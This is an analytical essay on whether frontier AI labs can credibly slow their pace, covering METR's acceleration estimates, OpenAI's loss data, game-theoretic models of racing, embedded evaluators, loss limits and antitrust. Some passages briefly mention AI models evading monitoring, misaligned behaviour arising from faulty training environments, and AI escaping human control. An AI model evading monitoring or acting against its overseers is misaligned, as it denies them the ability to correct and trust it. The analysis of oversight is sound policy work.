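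Part of the uncertainty comes from which models one counts. METR's figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. The steady acceleration appears once unreleased models are included. So outsiders who track only released models could miss either an acceleration or a slowdown.

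Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. This counts against the simplest momentum explanation, in which a lab trains bigger models because it has already bought the computers. That would produce steady growth in line with the contracts, but not a doubling of the pace. The contracts could still matter because Anthropic also needs computers to run the AI that assists its researchers.

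The blogger nostalgebraist gives a more ordinary explanation for the doubling in a reply to METR's findings, posted on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running page of comments started in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should by now be moving four times as fast as it originally did. Instead, each company's rate of improvement has doubled once, and Anthropic may just have benefited from the same technique a year later.

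This explanation fits the public scores well. METR saw internal evidence that may answer the objection, but it could not publish that evidence, so outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It would have reason to do this whether it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down or wanted to protect its lead.

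### OpenAI's falling loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on the company's own pace, giving the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. In that fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

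At those rates, four years of progress before the break would lower the loss by about 0.09, and nine months of progress after it would lower the loss by about 0.12. Loss fell about seven times as fast after the break, but the models' usefulness may not have grown at the same rate, since nobody knows how much a given fall in loss is worth in practice. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss also leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A lab could therefore produce much stronger models without lowering its loss.

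In gw's view, the loss fell fast mostly because OpenAI was catching up to where it would otherwise have been. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model, code-named Spud, that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. OpenAI then had plenty of unused computing power and could quickly train several larger models. If gw is right, the rate should drop again once OpenAI has caught up. This seems at least as likely as a lasting acceleration, given that the steep line covers less than a year.

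It is also the best support in the 2026 data for the momentum explanation. A company that has paid for more computers than it can use well will use them as soon as it works out how, whatever its rivals are doing.

### What the figures can show about September

The acceleration began long before the declarations. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had by July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for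 automated research.

| Evidence | Result | How much of it comes after September 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private risk report, August | One indicator implied 1.97 times the earlier pace | None |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November | 1.9 times the earlier pace since October 2025 | At most about seven weeks out of a year |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, November | Falling 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 | Very little, since the newest models probably finished pretraining earlier |
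| Releases from October to December | New top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | The releases, but probably little of the pretraining |

METR's estimate could hardly have detected a slowdown in the autumn. If Anthropic had been improving its models at twice the old pace and had returned to the old pace on September 12, its average for the year would have fallen from 2.0 to about 1.87 times the old pace by the end of October, a change well within METR's margin of error. The November figures therefore show how fast the labs were going when their leaders said it was too fast, but they don't prove that the labs ignored their own declarations.

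After the declarations, Anthropic did announce its arrangement for outside evaluators from METR in October, and OpenAI made similar agreements with four organisations in November. Neither step limits the speed of training, but a lab would need something similar to show its rivals that it had slowed down.

### Why the autumn was a weak test

A secure lead should ease a lab's fear, but no lab had one. Google took first place in the Artificial Analysis index in late October and lost it to Anthropic within three weeks. When leads are this short, a lab keeps scaling whether it is motivated by fear or greed.

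The public rankings may also be wrong about who is ahead, because every leading lab keeps unreleased models. A lab that sees a rival's new product in November has to guess what that rival is already using for its own research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

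Chinese labs took no part in any of this, and Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change in attitude in China. Even if all four American leaders had slowed down in a way the others could check, each could still have pointed to a Chinese competitor that had not. This weakens the test most for labs that really fear China, and it gives the others an excuse not to slow down.

Finally, the labs had nothing specific to comply with. None of the four statements on September 12 named a rate of progress, a way to measure it or a starting date, and the White House accord later that month did not limit speed either. METR measured the pace only at Anthropic. Google and SpaceXAI have published nothing comparable, so their rivals could not have known if either had slowed down that autumn.

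## What could make it safe for a lab to fall behind

If Google had slowed its training in October 2026, OpenAI would not have known. Even if it had known, it could have safely slowed its own training only if it expected Google to stay slow or could tolerate Google being ahead. A state with a secure second-strike force can tolerate a rival's new missiles because it could still retaliate after an attack. The equivalent for a lab is anything that lets it hold back without serious loss.

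Let *G* be what a lab gains by holding back instead of racing if its rivals also hold back, and let *L* be what it loses by holding back if they race. If *p* is the chance that the rivals hold back, holding back is better when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. With the payoffs used earlier for the assurance game, *G* is 1 and *L* is 2, so *p* must be above two-thirds, which is the threshold for trust.

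Inspections and common rules can raise *p*, a lab's confidence that its rivals will hold back. Anything that makes second place more bearable lowers *L*, the lab's loss if it holds back and they don't. If *L* falls to zero, the lab doesn't have to trust anybody. Submarines lowered *L* for states, but most of the proposals that labs made in the autumn of 2026 aim to raise *p*. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing even when its rivals hold back, so *G*, its gain from joining them, is negative and even complete trust isn't enough to make holding back worthwhile.

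### Evaluators inside the labs

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which he called the key to verifying any promise about pace. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

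Evaluators don't have to be infallible to be useful. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic is keeping to an agreed pace. Evaluators would give Anthropic a clean report 90% of the time if it is, and 30% of the time if it isn't. After a clean report, OpenAI should raise its estimate to 75%, which is enough trust to hold back. But if Anthropic could hide enough to get a clean report half the time while cheating, the estimate would rise only to 64%, and OpenAI would keep racing. (The figures are invented.)

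This makes redactions a serious problem. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence from its report and whether the findings depended on it, but not what the evidence was. Anthropic may well be right to worry about helping its competitors. The Americans could count Soviet silos without learning how to build a better missile, but evidence of how fast a lab is progressing can also reveal its methods.

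Labs may be able to show rivals how fast they are moving without revealing much about their methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three figures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures to shift if labs coordinate on pacing, and it plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor them. For example, a rival would learn little about Anthropic's methods from the share of computing power used for research, but would notice if that share suddenly doubled.

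Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay Hassabis published in July and is modeled on the body that regulates American stockbrokers, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Such tests could reassure a lab that its rivals' products are safe. They would do less to ease its fear of being outpaced, since a rival can get ahead by using a model internally for months before submitting it for testing.

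### What to count

When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their offensive missiles in 1972, they counted launchers because satellites could see silos and submarine yards. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile, and they did not agree to limit warheads until 1991, in a treaty that included on-site inspections. Labs also need something to count for a pacing agreement, and they may be similarly tempted to choose something because it is easy to count.

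*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 22, 2026) proposed "common limits", based on pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity) and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI published its own loss figures even though they would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood.

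Pachocki expects major new capabilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and expects current ways of auditing models to get worse at the same time. A model series would cross that range in about 11 months at the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for the years before 2026, or in about seven weeks at the faster rate since February. Labs may have little time to settle on a limit before they reach that range, and nobody has set one yet. OpenAI's wider proposal also leaves open the exact threshold and how to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

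The first difficulty is comparing models from different labs. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and log-perplexity is the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their scores are 0.90 and 0.60, and the second looks far more advanced. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. The labs could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts.

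凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers Kaplan's reply of December 4. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit on it could stop the weaker of two models first. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A lab could also change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no downside. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

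OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. If labs had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could have made most of its progress since then without breaking the agreement.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those additions cover the gap, but the more measures an agreement includes, the more a lab can argue about whether a rival has broken it.

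The AI Futures Project still thinks a limit on loss would be good, though less good than other proposals. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming the limit: a very capable model that never uses the letter Z would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would catch that, but they might struggle with a lab that changes how it splits text into tokens or trains its model to predict something other than the next token. Pachocki didn't specify who would judge such cases.

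Larsen and colleagues also worry about an "overhang", meaning progress that labs have made but aren't using. Suppose two labs respect a limit for a year, and each discovers methods that would make a model eight times as capable. On the last day, either could break the limit and leap ahead with one training run, which it could not have done on the first day. A limit on loss may therefore raise *p* at the start while steadily increasing *L*. Larsen and colleagues think the extra time probably justifies this, and they would also like to limit progress in pretraining methods.

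The project prefers a cap on the computing power that labs use for AI research. Chips are the closest AI equivalent to launchers, because they are physical objects and the largest data centres are easy to see. But a lab can switch a chip from serving customers to training a new model within hours. A cap would therefore also depend on evaluators inside the lab, because outsiders can count the chips but can't check how they are used.

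### A waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation at the end of November:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models, and the government can block both releases and internal use.
3. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators.
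4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
5. Labs may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

For the fourth, Amodei suggests requiring labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve their next ones. This is the only one of the five that clearly makes being behind less dangerous, because the leader can't immediately use its better model to pull further ahead. Suppose each new model takes three months to build with the help of the last one. A lab that is two months behind is then two thirds of a generation behind. If every lab has to wait three months before using a new model for research, a generation takes six months, and the same two months are only a third of a generation.

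Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own, which Lifland expects to delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks if the company keeps it up. It also committed to delaying a pretraining run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, that delay has an effect of only two or three days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A competitor that judged Anthropic's restraint by its pretraining schedule could therefore greatly overestimate it.

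### The White House accord and the antitrust obstacle

The labs' main joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. Altman wrote that the labs agreed in it to establish standards and best practices for safety, and Amodei says it also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord doesn't limit speed, so OpenAI could pass every audit while training its next model as fast as it can. It therefore gives Google little assurance that OpenAI is holding back, and it doesn't make Google any safer if OpenAI isn't. Altman hopes the labs will use the accord to discuss limits on loss.

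Vagueness is a problem beyond the accord. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice or how to enforce it, and expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version if no better one is ready.

A more definite agreement could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Customers may see a joint slowdown as that kind of agreement. Within about a week of the September declarations, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver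 and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

A lab can still legally decide to slow down alone. In Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt the common limits individually. That may be safer legally, but it makes the promise weaker because a lab can drop a pledge it made on its own, as Anthropic did with its 2023 pledge. An evaluator's report or a published loss curve can also reassure rivals without any agreement about output.

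Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, regard the industry's request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because labs that agreed to slow down could save billions on research without losing customers to each other, so companies that cared only about profit might want an exemption too. A law such as Amodei's waiting period avoids the problem, because the labs would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other. A lab would also find it harder to get out of a law than an agreement. But a US law or waiver would be only a partial solution for companies that sell worldwide, and Constantin notes that they have nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent.

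### How much of a slowdown China allows

None of these rules would bind Chinese labs, so Amodei would limit any slowdown to the length of the democracies' lead. If democracies slow down by more than that, he thinks, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could overtake them, take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and perhaps let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026) quotes this passage in *The Race to What?* and agrees that the United States can't stop while China carries on.

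But Bauschard thinks the rest of the argument is more asserted than demonstrated. A country can lead in models but trail in the robotics, factories or energy it needs to build drones. He also notes that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control, yet assumes it will obey governments when he discusses China. A huge American lead could itself be dangerous if Beijing thought it was losing its chance to respond, which would be a security dilemma in the original sense, between states.

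Amodei wrote that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But if the American lead is only a few months, his limit doesn't allow a slowdown that long unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, replies that the lead in months is the wrong measure. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. Parrack estimates that this makes the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally good. On those figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. With that advantage, an American lab could keep pace with its Chinese rival by putting two sevenths of its research computing into capability, and use the rest for safety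 and security.

Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China. Of these arguments, this one comes closest to nuclear sufficiency, because a country with many more AI defenders than its rival has attackers might tolerate losing its lead in research. But if China had a much more capable model, nine times as many weaker ones might not help. Parrack also warns that the American lead isn't worth much if China can steal or copy the models, and thinks a slower pace would leave time to improve security.

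Parrack's argument applies better to the country than to any single lab. If Anthropic alone moved most of its research computing to safety, it might still keep up with China, but OpenAI would overtake it.

Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any plausible American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, and wants to talk to China about safety while keeping export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also supports three bills for holding China back.

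Export controls could lengthen the American lead over China and so allow a longer slowdown. They could also convince Beijing that Washington wants dominance, which would make China less likely to hold back. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the United States visibly uses the extra time to slow down.

### Making second place bearable

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it if the rival was "value-aligned", cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. Under that arrangement, the lab that finished second would still have a part in the result. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

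This commitment addresses *L* directly, but it has gaps. OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and its founders had already suspected that Hassabis might become a dictator. The charter doesn't specify what OpenAI would get in return for its help. It also seems to be written for a race with one clear leader, whereas in late 2026 several labs were within weeks of each other. OpenAI now has hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts, which it would still have to pay for if it stopped competing. Two leading companies that joined forces would also attract antitrust scrutiny.

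A firm agreement to share the benefits might work better. Suppose that in the assurance game, a lab that races alone must give one point to the lab that held back. This lowers the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2 and raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1. A lab then does better by holding back if there is more than a one-third chance that its rival will too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a transfer of two points lowers the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3 and raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 2. Holding back is then better as long as there is any chance that the rival will do the same.

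A transfer can make it safe to fall behind only if it reaches whoever is afraid of losing. Under a proposed windfall clause, labs would promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. That could comfort researchers who worry about one company owning the future, but it would do nothing for investors in the lab that came second.

Labs could share access to their models instead of money, as Anthropic did when it gave selected organisations early use of Mythos. A lab that held back would have less to fear from the leader if it could count on using the leader's best model for safety research and cyber defence. Britain and France similarly relied on American protection when they kept their nuclear forces small. But the leader would have to keep its promise even when it is far ahead and needs the other lab least.

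### If labs scale for gain

Reassurance does little to slow a lab that would keep scaling even if its rivals stopped. The table compares how each measure affects a lab that is mainly afraid of falling behind and one that mainly wants the rewards of leading.

| Measure | A lab driven by fear | A lab driven by gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | More confident that rivals are holding back, if evaluators can report on pace | No reason to slow, but harder to break a law secretly |
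| **Common limits on loss** | More confident at first, less so as unused methods accumulate | Shifts its effort to reinforcement learning |
| **Legal waiting period** | Less to fear from a rival's small lead | Complies if the penalty exceeds the profit from breaking the rule |
| **White House accord** | Learns that rivals are careful, not that they are slow | Little changes |
| **Antitrust exemption** | Can make firmer agreements with rivals | May use it to cut costs jointly |
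| **Slower progress in China** | Can afford a longer slowdown | Loses an excuse |
| **Assistance or shared benefits** | Second place costs less | Has less to win, so it joins only if bound in advance |

Penalties can make the other measures matter to a gain-driven lab. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 1.5 points on any lab that races lowers the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3.5, and for racing together from 2 to 0.5. Holding back is then better if the rival is more likely than not to hold back too, so evaluators become useful. If the fine is above 2, the lab does better to hold back whatever its rival does.

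Karpf makes the same point without the arithmetic when he argues that regulation shapes what the market rewards. Legal liability for harm can also reduce the profit from racing, and Amodei wants to keep it alongside new rules. But liability makes a lab pay only for harm that someone can prove in court it caused. A lab confident in its safeguards would expect to pay very little, so liability would hardly slow it.
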